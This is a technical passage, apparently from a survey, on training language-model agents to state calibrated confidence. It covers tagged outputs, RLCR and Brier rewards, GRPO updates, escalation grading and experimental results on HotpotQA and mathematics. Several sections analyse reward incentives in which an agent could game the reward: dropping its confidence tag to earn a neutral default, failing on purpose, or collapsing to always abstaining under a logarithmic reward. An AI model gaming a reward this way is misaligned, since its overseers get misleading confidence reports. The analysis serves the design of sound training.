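A confidence reward is computed from an outcome, which the grader supplies, and a confidence number, which the agent has to state in its own text. A developer therefore has to decide where the agent writes the number, which event it refers to, and what to do when the agent leaves it out.

### Where the agent writes the number

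In the simplest arrangement, the agent follows instructions to write its confidence between an opening and a closing tag, and a program extracts the number. Damani and colleagues, Xuan and colleagues, and Hathidara all use this method.

A developer can instead make confidence a required field of the final tool call. For the double-charge ticket, the submission tool would take a decision and a confidence, and the software would reject any call missing either one.

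A program can also prompt for confidence separately once the agent has finished. This takes another model call, but it works with agents that weren't trained to report confidence. Damani and colleagues used a version of this method to test their correctness-trained model. They appended the start of a sentence about confidence to the model's output and let the model fill in the number.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared all three arrangements in agents that search the web to answer hard research questions. The study collected confidence at every step, not only with the final answer. The table shows its prompts alongside two of the training methods.

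| Method | Position of the number | Event that the prompt asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Tag after the answer and a written analysis | The solution is right |
| Hathidara | Tag on the line after the action | The episode will succeed |
| Li and colleagues, tool field | Last field of each tool call | This step will find relevant information |
| Li and colleagues, tag | After the reasoning, before the tool call | The current path will lead to the right answer |
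| Li and colleagues, separate question | Extra model call after each step | The current path will lead to the right answer |

The comparison used one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on an English and a Chinese set of browsing questions. In all three arrangements, confidence was a poor predictor of the outcome until the agent was about to finish, so the position of the number evidently didn't produce that pattern. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of position, because with the tool-field prompt the agent also reports its confidence in a different event.

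### Which event the number is about

The prompt's wording matters because the same confidence number can be reasonable for one question but not another. Li and colleagues used the tool-field prompt in their main experiments. At the end of an episode, the agents' average confidence was 65%, their success rate was 31%, and ECE was 0.34. Some of this gap may be overconfidence, but some may come from how the question was worded. A last search can easily have a 65% chance of finding something relevant when the final answer has only a 31% chance of being right.

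For a terminal action, the agent should report the probability that the grader will judge the action correct. On the support desk, the instruction might read, "Give the probability, from 0 to 100, that the decision you are submitting matches the resolution on file." A vaguer request, such as "How confident are you?", leaves it unclear whether the number refers to the diagnosis, the refund policy or the customer's reaction.

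Training moves the reported confidence towards how often Y = 1, whatever the prompt asks for, so the confidence also reflects the grader's mistakes. Damani and colleagues grade HotpotQA answers by exact string match, so a calibrated model has to allow for the chance that its answer is right but worded differently from the answer key. For mathematics, they kept only problems with numerical answers because they found that grading errors could make training unstable.

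### What comes before the number

A language model generates text in order, so the confidence it reports can depend only on the text before it. If it reported confidence before reasoning, the number could reflect only how hard the ticket looks at first sight.

The agent should also report its confidence after it decides. The earlier odds for the double-charge ticket were 55% "refund", 25% "refuse" and 20% "pass to engineers". If the agent picks each decision with those same probabilities, its chance of being right before it picks is 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.20², or about 41%. Once it has written "refund", the chance is 55%. A confidence reported before the decision averages over decisions that the agent didn't take.

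Damani and colleagues have the model write an analysis of its uncertainty after it gives the answer and before it gives the confidence number. Their longer prompt tells the model to name specific points where it could be wrong and to mention other approaches that might lead to a different answer, but not to try to fix the answer. The model may also say that it can't find any more problems.

To test how much the analysis contributes, they told the RLCR model to skip it, which raised ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average output from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the correctness-trained model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. However, the RLCR model had written an analysis throughout training, so a model trained without one might have an ECE below 0.09.

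The analyses were less useful in mathematics, where they were generic and rarely referred to particular steps. To improve them, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This improved the confidence reports on mathematics but reduced accuracy on other subjects.

### Numbers or words

A scoring rule requires a number, so a developer who wants the agent to say "low", "medium" or "high" has to assign a probability to each word. Asking for a percentage avoids this step, but the instructions should state the scale, because a program that uses a 0 to 100 scale will treat "0.9" as 0.9% even if the agent meant 90%.

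Developers can train a model on numbers and show words to users. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to state percentages, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" instead. The words ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well as the percentages did. This test couldn't measure calibration because the words had no assigned probabilities.

### How to grade an escalation

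If an agent can escalate a ticket to a human, the grader needs a rule for scoring the escalation. Under RLCR, an agent that attempts a ticket with probability p of success, and reports p as its confidence, earns p² on average. If the grader counts every escalation as a failure, escalating earns at most 0, so the agent never has a reason to do it. If every escalation counts as a success, the agent can collect the full reward by escalating every ticket and stating 100% confidence.

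One solution is to grade the escalation like any other decision. "Pass to engineers" is right if a reviewer agrees that the ticket needed an engineer, and a confidence of 70% means a 70% chance that the reviewer will agree. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, do something similar with small models that sort court letters and other items for a single organisation. Their models can choose "none of these", and the training data mark the cases where that is correct. The researchers also adjust the probability of "none of these" when they know how often it will be correct in use, because that rate can differ from the rate in the training data.

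If nobody can judge whether an escalation was right, the developer can give every escalation a fixed reward a and leave the confidence reported with it unscored. Under RLCR, an agent that honestly reports its chance of success p then has a higher expected reward from attempting the task than from escalating when p² is greater than a. To make the agent escalate when its chance of success is below 30%, the developer would set a to 0.09. For a 60% threshold, a would be 0.36.

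The developer can also have a separate rule, rather than the agent, choose which decisions go to a person. The agent always submits a decision with a confidence, and the rule sends any decision below a confidence threshold to a person before anyone pays a refund. Every training rollout then has an outcome to learn from, and the company can change the threshold without retraining the agent. Antunes and colleagues also use such thresholds.

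### When the report is missing

Untrained models often fail to follow the required format. In one of Hathidara's tests, on a simulated shopping site called WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote a well-formed confidence tag in 8% of samples. Training on the task reward alone raised the rate to 56%. Including any of six confidence scores in the reward raised it to 100%.

Developers enforce the format through the reward. Damani and colleagues add a format reward for outputs that contain all the required tags in the right order. Xuan and colleagues subtract a penalty if the confidence tag is missing or the rest of the structure is wrong. If they can't extract a number, they score the rollout with a default confidence, so the agent still learns whether its answer was right. Hathidara gives a reward of 0.2 for a well-formed confidence tag and treats a missing or malformed one as 50% confidence.

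Scoring a missing report with a neutral default can reward an agent for leaving out its confidence. Hathidara's confidence score is 1 − (c − Y)², and a missing report earns 0.75 whether the episode succeeds or fails. An agent that states 95% confidence on tasks where it succeeds 10% of the time averages only 0.39, made up of 0.19 for its reports and 0.20 for the format, so it would earn more by dropping the tag. A calibrated agent averages at least 0.75 before the format reward and so has no such incentive. The perfect compliance on WebShop suggests that the agents there overcame the problem. A developer can remove the risk by giving a missing report the worst possible confidence score, which is 0 here.

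Defaults can also distort the evaluation. The untrained WebShop agent omitted or garbled the tag in 92% of samples, and each of those counted as 50% confidence, so its AUROC of 0.50 is weak evidence that it couldn't tell its successes from its failures. If the missing tags were spread evenly over successes and failures, about 85% of the pairs in the AUROC were ties, and even perfect ranking of the other pairs would have given only about 0.58. The improvement after training therefore reflects both better judgement and better formatting. Damani and colleagues avoid this problem in their evaluations by asking again when the number is missing.

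### One GRPO update

Most of these experiments train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several rollouts of the same task. Damani and colleagues sample 32 rollouts per question, and Hathidara samples six per task when training a live agent. (Hathidara also tried alternatives to GRPO, with mixed results.) One update works like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times.
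2. The reward function scores each rollout.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each score. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
4. It changes the model so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose the agent attempts the double-charge ticket four times. It decides correctly once, with 90% confidence, and incorrectly three times, with 90%, 30% and 50% confidence. The average RLCR reward is −0.04, and the average correctness-only reward is 0.25.

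| Outcome | Stated confidence | RLCR reward | RLCR advantage | Correctness-only advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | +1.03 | +0.75 |
| 0 | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.77 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.25 |

The correctness-only reward treats the three failures alike. RLCR discourages the failure at 90% about fifteen times as strongly as the one at 30%.

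A single group can push the confidence in the wrong direction, because honest reports are guaranteed to earn the most only on average and each update uses only a small sample. Here, the successful rollout reinforces "90%" even though the agent succeeded in only one of four attempts. If its true chance of success on this ticket is 25%, stating 90% earns −0.36 on average and stating 25% earns 0.06, so training over many groups favors the lower number.

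Suppose that all four attempts fail, with the same confidences as before. Under the correctness-only reward, every rollout gets 0, so every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing. The RLCR rewards are −0.81, −0.81, −0.09 and −0.25, with an average of −0.49. The advantages are −0.32, −0.32, +0.40 and +0.24, so the update makes lower confidences more likely. If every rollout succeeds, the update makes higher confidences more likely. The agent can therefore still learn to adjust its confidence on tasks that are too hard or too easy to improve its decisions.

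This works only if the reports differ. If the agent states 95% in all four failed rollouts, they all earn −0.90 and every advantage is 0 again. Sampling therefore needs enough randomness to vary the stated confidence before GRPO can correct it.

The usual version of GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Damani and colleagues omit this step because they think doing so may help on examples where the confidence is badly wrong. For example, the agent might state 10% twice and 90% twice in one group of four failures, and 2% twice and 3% twice in another. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.40 in the first group and ±0.00025 in the second. With it, they are ±1 in both, so the difference between 2% and 3% counts as much as the difference between 10% and 90%.

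### Which tokens get the credit

GRPO normally applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. The log searches, the decision and the digits of the confidence all get the same push, although the digits are only a few tokens out of hundreds. The RLCR advantage in the example above is really the sum of an advantage for the outcome and an advantage for the confidence score:

| Outcome | Stated confidence | Outcome part | Confidence part | Sum |
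|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.75 | +0.28 | +1.03 |
| 0 | 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.52 | −0.77 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.25 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.04 | −0.21 |

In the third rollout, the agent made a wrong decision but sensibly reported only 30% confidence in it. With shared credit, the update slightly discourages both the decision and the low confidence. If the agent had reported 10%, the rollout's total advantage would have been +0.01, and the update would have slightly reinforced the wrong decision.

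A developer could apply the outcome part of the reward to the tokens up to the decision and the confidence part to the tokens after it. For the confidence tokens, this mainly reduces noise. The agent writes the number after submitting its decision, so the number can't affect the outcome, and the outcome part would average out over many rollouts.

Separate credit rewards the decision tokens only for the outcome, so their expected reward is p instead of RLCR's p², and the same increase in p adds as much reward on a hard task as on an easy one. Failing on purpose would then never increase the reward, whatever the weight on the Brier term. The drawback is that the agent's earlier steps, such as checking the logs to find out how sure it should be, would get no credit for making its confidence more accurate.

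Hathidara assigns credit by step instead. The agent states a confidence at each step, and each step's advantage is the sum of an outcome part and a part for that step's own reward. A bad confidence report at step 3 therefore doesn't lower the credit for a good one at step 10, but the action and the confidence within a step still receive the same credit.

### When supervised training is enough

Reinforcement learning isn't always necessary. *ConfTuner* trains confidence by ordinary supervised learning, in which the model adjusts its output to reduce an error that a program can calculate directly. The model answers a question, and a grader marks the answer right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). At the point where the model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability qᵢ to each whole number i from 0 to N, where N is usually 100. The loss is the average squared error over all these numbers:

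loss = Σᵢ qᵢ · (y − i/N)²

If the answer is wrong and the model puts 60% probability on "90" and 40% on "30", the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.09, or about 0.52. The loss is lowest on average when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to its true chance of being right. Computing the loss requires only the grader's verdict on each answer, not a "correct" confidence for each question.

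Reinforcement learning with the Brier score optimizes the same objective less directly, by sampling one number, scoring it and adjusting the model. Averaged over many samples, the score is exactly the negative of this loss. Supervised training computes that average directly, so it provides a training signal for "30" even when the model would have written "90", and it still works when the model always writes the same number.

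*ConfTuner* reports that after training on HotpotQA, ECE on held-out HotpotQA questions fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model of the same size. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. The Qwen model's ECE on grade-school mathematics stayed at 0.13.

The loss improves the confidence report but not the answer. To make better decisions, an agent has to try actions, and the environment shows only the outcome of the action it chose. Antunes and colleagues give the example of sending a letter to one department, which shows whether that department was right but not which other department would have been. Similarly, a support desk that wrongly refuses a refund learns of the mistake but may not learn whether it should have paid or called an engineer. Reinforcement learning suits this because it needs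 a reward only for the action taken.

The confidence doesn't have this problem, because once the outcome is known, a program can compute what every possible number would have scored. A developer could therefore train the decisions by reinforcement learning and the number by supervised learning on the same rollouts. This is more complicated if the model writes an analysis before giving the number, because the analysis is itself sampled text, and the supervised loss on the number doesn't show which analysis would have been better.

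There is also a setting in which the two methods give the same average update. Suppose a model chooses among a fixed list of options and its confidence in each is simply the probability pₐ that it assigns to option a. Let cₐ be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The model samples an option and earns the reward cₐ − pₐ, so it gains more for a right choice that it thought unlikely and loses more for a wrong choice that it thought likely. The average policy-gradient update is

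Σₐ pₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇log pₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)²

The first step uses pₐ ∇log pₐ = ∇pₐ, and the second is the chain rule in reverse. The last sum is the Brier score over all the options, so the average update equals half a gradient-descent step on the Brier score. Antunes and colleagues report this identity and credit it to the developer of eve-rlcd, a small open-source decision model.

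For the double-charge ticket, the probabilities are 55% for "refund" and 25% and 20% for the other two decisions. If "refund" is right, the reward is +0.45 for choosing it and −0.25 or −0.20 for choosing one of the others. The training program uses only whether the sampled decision was right, yet on average it moves all three probabilities as if the correct answer were known. When the correct answers are known in advance, as in the synthetic data that Antunes and colleagues use, minimising the Brier score directly has the same optimum without the noise from sampling.

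With a correctness-only reward, the same calculation gives Σₐ cₐ ∇pₐ, which always raises the probability of the correct option. If "refund" is right on 55% of similar tickets, this update keeps pushing its probability towards 100%, whereas the Brier update settles at 55%. But the identity applies to the probability the model assigns to an option, not to a number it writes down. An agent that searches logs, reasons in text and then writes "80%" has no fixed list of decisions with readable probabilities, so it needs a separate score for the written number.

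## What has training achieved when the final action is a single answer?

Most experiments on training stated confidence use question answering. The model reads a question, reasons in text and submits an answer with a confidence level. It has no tools, so the answer is its only action. This makes the experiments cheap to run and easy to grade, and they give the clearest evidence so far that models can learn to report useful confidence from outcomes alone.

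### RLCR on questions with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which depends on two passages. To create uncertainty, they deleted both from a third of the questions and one from another third. Irrelevant passages brought the total for every question to eight.

One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with the supporting evidence deleted. The model trained only on correctness answered "American". The RLCR model used the remaining passages, which placed him in French and Italian films, to answer "French" with 40% confidence. Exact matching marks both answers wrong because the answer key has "Lithuanian-born French", but only the RLCR model gave the reader a reason to check its answer.

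On 1,000 test questions with all the evidence present, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for correctness-only training. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference is too small to show that calibration reduced accuracy. On 500 questions with evidence deleted as in training, RLCR's ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.54 for correctness-only training.

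On the complete questions, RLCR improved mostly by lowering confidence overall, and much less by distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that stated 62% confidence on every question would have a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.37 for the correctness-trained model and 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR was better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers when evidence was missing, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.69 on the complete questions, probably because a missing passage is an obvious reason for doubt.

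The size of the gain depends on the model. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09. With the newer Qwen3-8B, it only cut ECE from 0.36 to 0.23 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58. Accuracy stayed within a point of correctness-only training with both models.

Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for abstaining, giving it 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then asked this model for a confidence, its ECE was 0.31. That reward only trains the model to tell whether its chance of being right is above 50%, so it does little to teach the difference between 60% and 90%.

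### Unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues then tested the HotpotQA-trained models on six other datasets. Average ECE was 0.21 for RLCR and 0.46 for correctness-only training. RLCR also had higher average accuracy (56.2% against 53.9%), mostly because of two mathematics datasets.

The average hides large differences between datasets. The last column of the table gives the Brier score of a model that has RLCR's accuracy and reports that accuracy as its confidence on every question.

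| Test set | RLCR accuracy | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR | Brier, RLCR | Brier, constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
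| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

RLCR beats the constant report only on TriviaQA. The RLCR model is far too confident on SimpleQA, where it is usually wrong, and not confident enough on CommonsenseQA, where it is usually right. The correctness-trained model looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it reports near-certainty on every dataset and is right about 91% of the time on that one.

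The constant report is a demanding comparison, since nobody knows a model's accuracy on a new task in advance. Still, it shows that the model trained with RLCR kept some ability to rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct (average AUROC was 0.68, against 0.50 for correctness-only training), but couldn't reliably judge how hard an unfamiliar set of questions was. A company that moved such a model to a new kind of ticket would need to recheck the model's confidence against real outcomes.

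### Mathematics, and a warm-up that backfired

Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over three test sets. RLCR was about as accurate as correctness-only training (72.7% against 72.9%) and had a lower ECE (0.10 against 0.26).

The supervised warm-up on DeepSeek-R1's uncertainty analyses lowered ECE further, to 0.08, and raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78. But on five datasets outside mathematics, accuracy was 43.8% with the warm-up and 50.9% without it. The researchers, who first suspected that the model had forgotten what it knew, read its outputs and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number between the answer tags.

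Adding an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there for non-mathematical questions raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit. It also raised ECE on those datasets from 0.18 to 0.21, still below the 0.25 of RLCR without the warm-up.

### Is a separate classifier better?

Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier, as large as the correctness-trained model, to judge whether that model's answers were correct. On HotpotQA, the better of the classifier's two versions had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, slightly worse than RLCR on both. On mathematics, both versions had an AUROC of 0.78, well above plain RLCR and equal to RLCR with the warm-up.

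The classifiers did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar questions. After HotpotQA training, their average AUROC was 0.58 and 0.60, against 0.68 for RLCR, and their ECE was 0.24 and 0.33, against 0.21. Their calibration also varied widely across datasets: one had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA, much better than RLCR, but 0.63 on GSM8K.

Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may transfer better because the model reasons about its uncertainty, because its confidence has to adjust as its answers improve during training, or because one network uses the same internal representations to answer and to estimate confidence. Their experiments don't separate these explanations.

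### Training the confidence but not the answer

*Rewarding Doubt* uses a narrower design that rewards only the confidence report. Llama-3-8B-Instruct first answers a TriviaQA question from memory. The training program then treats that answer as fixed text, and the model writes a confidence from 0 to 10. The program rewards only the confidence tokens, using the logarithmic score with probabilities limited to between 0.001 and 0.999.

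Because the reward can't change the answer, the model can't increase its reward by failing on purpose. The logarithmic rule is therefore safe here without an added reward for success. However, this training doesn't improve the answers, and accuracy was 63.1% before and after.

| Source of confidence, TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.11 | 0.82 |
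| Probe on the model's activations | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Stated, after training | 0.02 | 0.86 |

After training, the model's stated confidence matched the probe on calibration and ranked answers slightly better. Producing it also takes much less computation at inference than sampling ten answers. The model mostly stated 8 or more before training and used a wider range afterwards. Four other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters all improved, although less evenly. Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.91, but its ECE was still 0.15.

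Training the Llama model on TriviaQA lowered its ECE on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 0.45 to 0.11 and raised its AUROC from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, ECE stayed at about 0.29 while AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. As with RLCR, the ranking improved on both new datasets, but calibration improved on only one.

Damani and colleagues tested a similar idea by starting from their correctness-trained model and applying the Brier score only to the uncertainty analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so the model had learned little more than its average success rate. They suggest that the correctness-trained model was a poor starting point because its outputs may have lost the variety that reinforcement learning needs.

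Another experiment replaced the Brier term in RLCR with the logarithmic score, this time letting training change the answer too. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with zero confidence if it was unsure. Under the logarithmic reward, the model gave that response on nearly every question and scored 0% accuracy with perfect calibration, as the theory predicts when the chance of success is this low. Under the Brier reward, it reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02.

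On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version didn't collapse. It reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, both slightly worse than ordinary RLCR. Damani and colleagues think that collapse depends on the data and model size. The toy prompt also told the model how to give up, while the HotpotQA model would have had to discover this itself.

### Stated confidence against a critic network

Some reinforcement learning algorithms already produce an estimate of success. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward the model will receive from any point in its text. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's prediction at the last token estimates the probability that the answer is right. The critic learns by minimising squared error, so it is in effect trained on the Brier score.

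Wu and colleagues compared this estimate with stated confidence. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition-style problems, and on SimpleQA. Accuracy on BeyondAIME was between 36% and 40% for every trained version. The ECE here is a smoothed variant that doesn't use bins.

| Source of confidence | BeyondAIME ECE | BeyondAIME AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
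|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, untrained model | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Stated, correctness-only reward | 0.56 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Critic, correctness-only reward | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Stated, RLCR's reward | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

On BeyondAIME, the critic was better calibrated, but the stated confidence ranked answers slightly better. On two easier competition sets, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, stated confidence again ranked answers better, as measured by AUROC, while each method had the lower calibration error (ECE) on one of the two sets. A developer who already trains with PPO can therefore get a good confidence estimate from the critic without extra training, but has to keep the critic and run it alongside the model.

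Wu and colleagues conclude from SimpleQA that calibration is a transferable skill that doesn't depend on factual knowledge. The improvement in AUROC supports part of this, since a model trained only on mathematics became better at ranking its factual answers. The ECE doesn't support the conclusion. The RLCR-trained model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.46 means that its confidence was far too high. Reporting 6% confidence for every answer would have given a much lower ECE. Wu and colleagues describe the model's calibration as comparable with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini was also very overconfident, with an ECE of 0.45.

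The critic was less useful for individual steps. Wu and colleagues found that its estimate fell when the model reached a contradiction, not at the earlier step that contained the mistake. One would expect this from a network that predicts the final outcome rather than whether the current step is correct.

Training the model to state a confidence for each step of its written solution was more successful. The lowest of these numbers was the confidence in the whole answer, and the Brier-based reward scored it against the outcome. Nobody labelled the steps during training, but when GPT-5 later judged them, AUROC for individual steps had risen from 0.62 to 0.79. The model was still overconfident about the steps, with an ECE of 0.26.

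### Calibrating the decision token instead

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) works with the probability that a model assigns to its final decision, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe" in content moderation. Reading this probability doesn't require the model to generate extra text, which matters for a system that checks millions of messages. Again, the difficulty is that a model that reasons first has usually decided before it reaches the decision token.

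They tested this explanation in two ways. First, they sampled 64 attempts per question from untrained Qwen3 models of three sizes. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the attempts, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. Second, they replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from another question that had led to a different decision. The model switched to that decision in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability near 1. The decision token evidently follows from the reasoning's conclusion, and its probability reflects almost no uncertainty about whether the reasoning is sound.

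Yaldiz and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning can't calibrate the token's probability, because there are almost no well-calibrated attempts to reinforce. The correctness-only reward wouldn't favour such attempts anyway, but even a reward that scored the token's probability would vary very little between attempts.

Their remedy uses GRPO to train every token except the decision token on correctness, and a supervised loss to train the decision token. The supervised loss pushes the decision's probability towards 1 if the decision is right, and pushes all the options towards equal probability if it is wrong. The table compares the results for Qwen3-8B after training on 500 examples per task.

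| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | Moderation accuracy | Moderation ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.17 | 81.8% | 0.17 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 81.3% | 0.06 | 88.1% | 0.04 |
| GRPO, correctness-only | 83.8% | 0.15 | 88.8% | 0.11 |
| GRPO with the token loss | 82.4% | 0.11 | 88.5% | 0.07 |

The token loss removes some of the overconfidence but has a built-in upward bias. With K options and a probability p of being right, the loss is lowest when the decision token has probability p + (1 − p)/K. For a safe-or-unsafe decision with a 70% chance of being right, that is 85%. At the 88.5% accuracy in the table, perfect training would still leave the model overconfident by about 6 points on average, close to the measured ECE of 0.07. A user could use the formula to correct the raw probability for this bias.

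Supervised training without reasoning had the lowest ECE on both tasks, and on moderation it lost less than a point of accuracy. Developers may not need reinforcement learning for tasks that need little reasoning. For harder tasks, having the model write its confidence after the answer avoids the problem Yaldiz and colleagues found, because the model can write different numbers after the same reasoning and training can reinforce the better ones.

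### Asking about the reasoning as well

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two confidences, a in its answer and r in its reasoning, and subtract an extra penalty from RLCR's reward:

1 − (1 − a)² − λ₁(a − r)² for a success

−a² − λ₂r² for a failure

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. After a success, the model loses reward if the two confidences differ. After a failure, it loses reward for confidence in its reasoning. Only the final answer is graded, so r is never checked directly against whether the reasoning was sound.

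Lee and Lee retrained RLCR for comparison and tested on six mathematics sets, including the difficult AIME problems.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B ECE | Llama-8B accuracy | Llama-8B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 59.5% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 52.1% | 0.29 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 56.7% | 0.25 |

On datasets outside mathematics, RL-ARC lowered ECE from 0.20 to 0.16 for the Qwen model and from 0.28 to 0.19 for the Llama model, a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

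These results weaken the claim that RLCR does not reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss on mathematics with the same Qwen model, while Lee and Lee found a loss of 2 points with Qwen and more than 7 with Llama. Harder test problems could explain part of the difference, because RLCR's reward gives a model little incentive to improve on tasks it rarely solves, but neither experiment isolates that cause.

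The lower ECE also has an explanation that doesn't involve better judgement. The extra penalty makes the reward improper. For any positive weights, the best answer confidence is below the true probability of success. If both weights are 1, it is

a = p / (1 + p(1 − p))

so a model with a 70% chance of being right should state 58%. This push towards lower numbers would offset overconfidence left over from ordinary training and reduce ECE, even if the model learned nothing about its reasoning. AUROC is a better test because a uniform shift can't change it. On mathematics it rose from 0.76 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.80 to 0.81 for Llama. The evidence that confidence in the reasoning adds information therefore rests mainly on one of the three models.

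### Choosing among several answers

Developers often sample several answers to one question and take the most common one. They can also weight each answer by the model's stated confidence. Suppose three attempts at the double-charge ticket end in "refuse" with 30% confidence each, and two end in "refund" with 70% each. "Refuse" wins a plain vote by 3 to 2, but "refund" wins the weighted vote by 1.4 to 0.9.

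Damani and colleagues found that weighting votes by RLCR's confidences was more accurate than plain voting, averaged over seven datasets. It was also more accurate than taking the most confident answer. Averaging several confidence reports for the same answer improved the Brier score only modestly, because the reports mostly agreed.

Calibration doesn't guarantee this benefit. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that produces one right and one wrong answer to a question and states 50% confidence in both. The model is perfectly calibrated, but those numbers don't help anyone choose between the answers. Calibration training mostly teaches the model which questions it gets right, whereas voting requires it to tell which of its answers to the same question is better.

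Researchers can also use the sampled answers to check the confidences without an answer key. If only one answer can be right, the confidences in the different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR's sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA. They also found that its sums were above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, but closer to 1 than the correctness-trained model's.

### Does training create the signal or expose it?

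Training might teach a model something new about its own reliability, or it might teach the model to put into words information its internal state already contains. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation.

The TriviaQA results in *Rewarding Doubt* are the most direct evidence. Before any confidence training, Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59, while a probe on its activations reached 0.82, so the activations already held information about correctness that the model didn't use when stating its confidence. Training raised the AUROC of the stated confidence to 0.86. The remaining 0.04 could come from information that training added, or from information the probe missed because it read only one layer.

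Wu and colleagues' critic supports the same conclusion. It was trained only on whether answers were right, yet it ranked the answers to BeyondAIME almost as well as the confidence trained with RLCR's reward. Training can therefore produce a signal of which answers are likely to be right without rewarding honest reporting, but that reward is needed for the model to express the signal in its own text.

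Damani and colleagues tested whether RLCR's written uncertainty analyses contain information that the solutions don't. They trained one classifier on solutions with analyses and another on solutions from the correctness-trained model, which have none. The analyses helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion both kinds did about equally well, so a capable classifier could already find the reasons for doubt in the solution itself. The analysis makes those reasons easier to find, which may be why it helps the model choose a confidence score.

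If training mainly exposes an existing signal, it can't help much where that signal is weak. That would explain why AUROC on GPQA reached only 0.55 with RLCR, even though ECE fell from 0.60 to 0.16. The model reported lower confidence in its answers to these graduate science questions after training, but its confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### From one answer to a whole episode

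These experiments show that a model can learn to state useful probabilities when its only feedback is whether each answer was right or wrong, though its accuracy usually drops slightly. An agent's final report is also text that gets a single right-or-wrong verdict, so the same rewards can be used unchanged.

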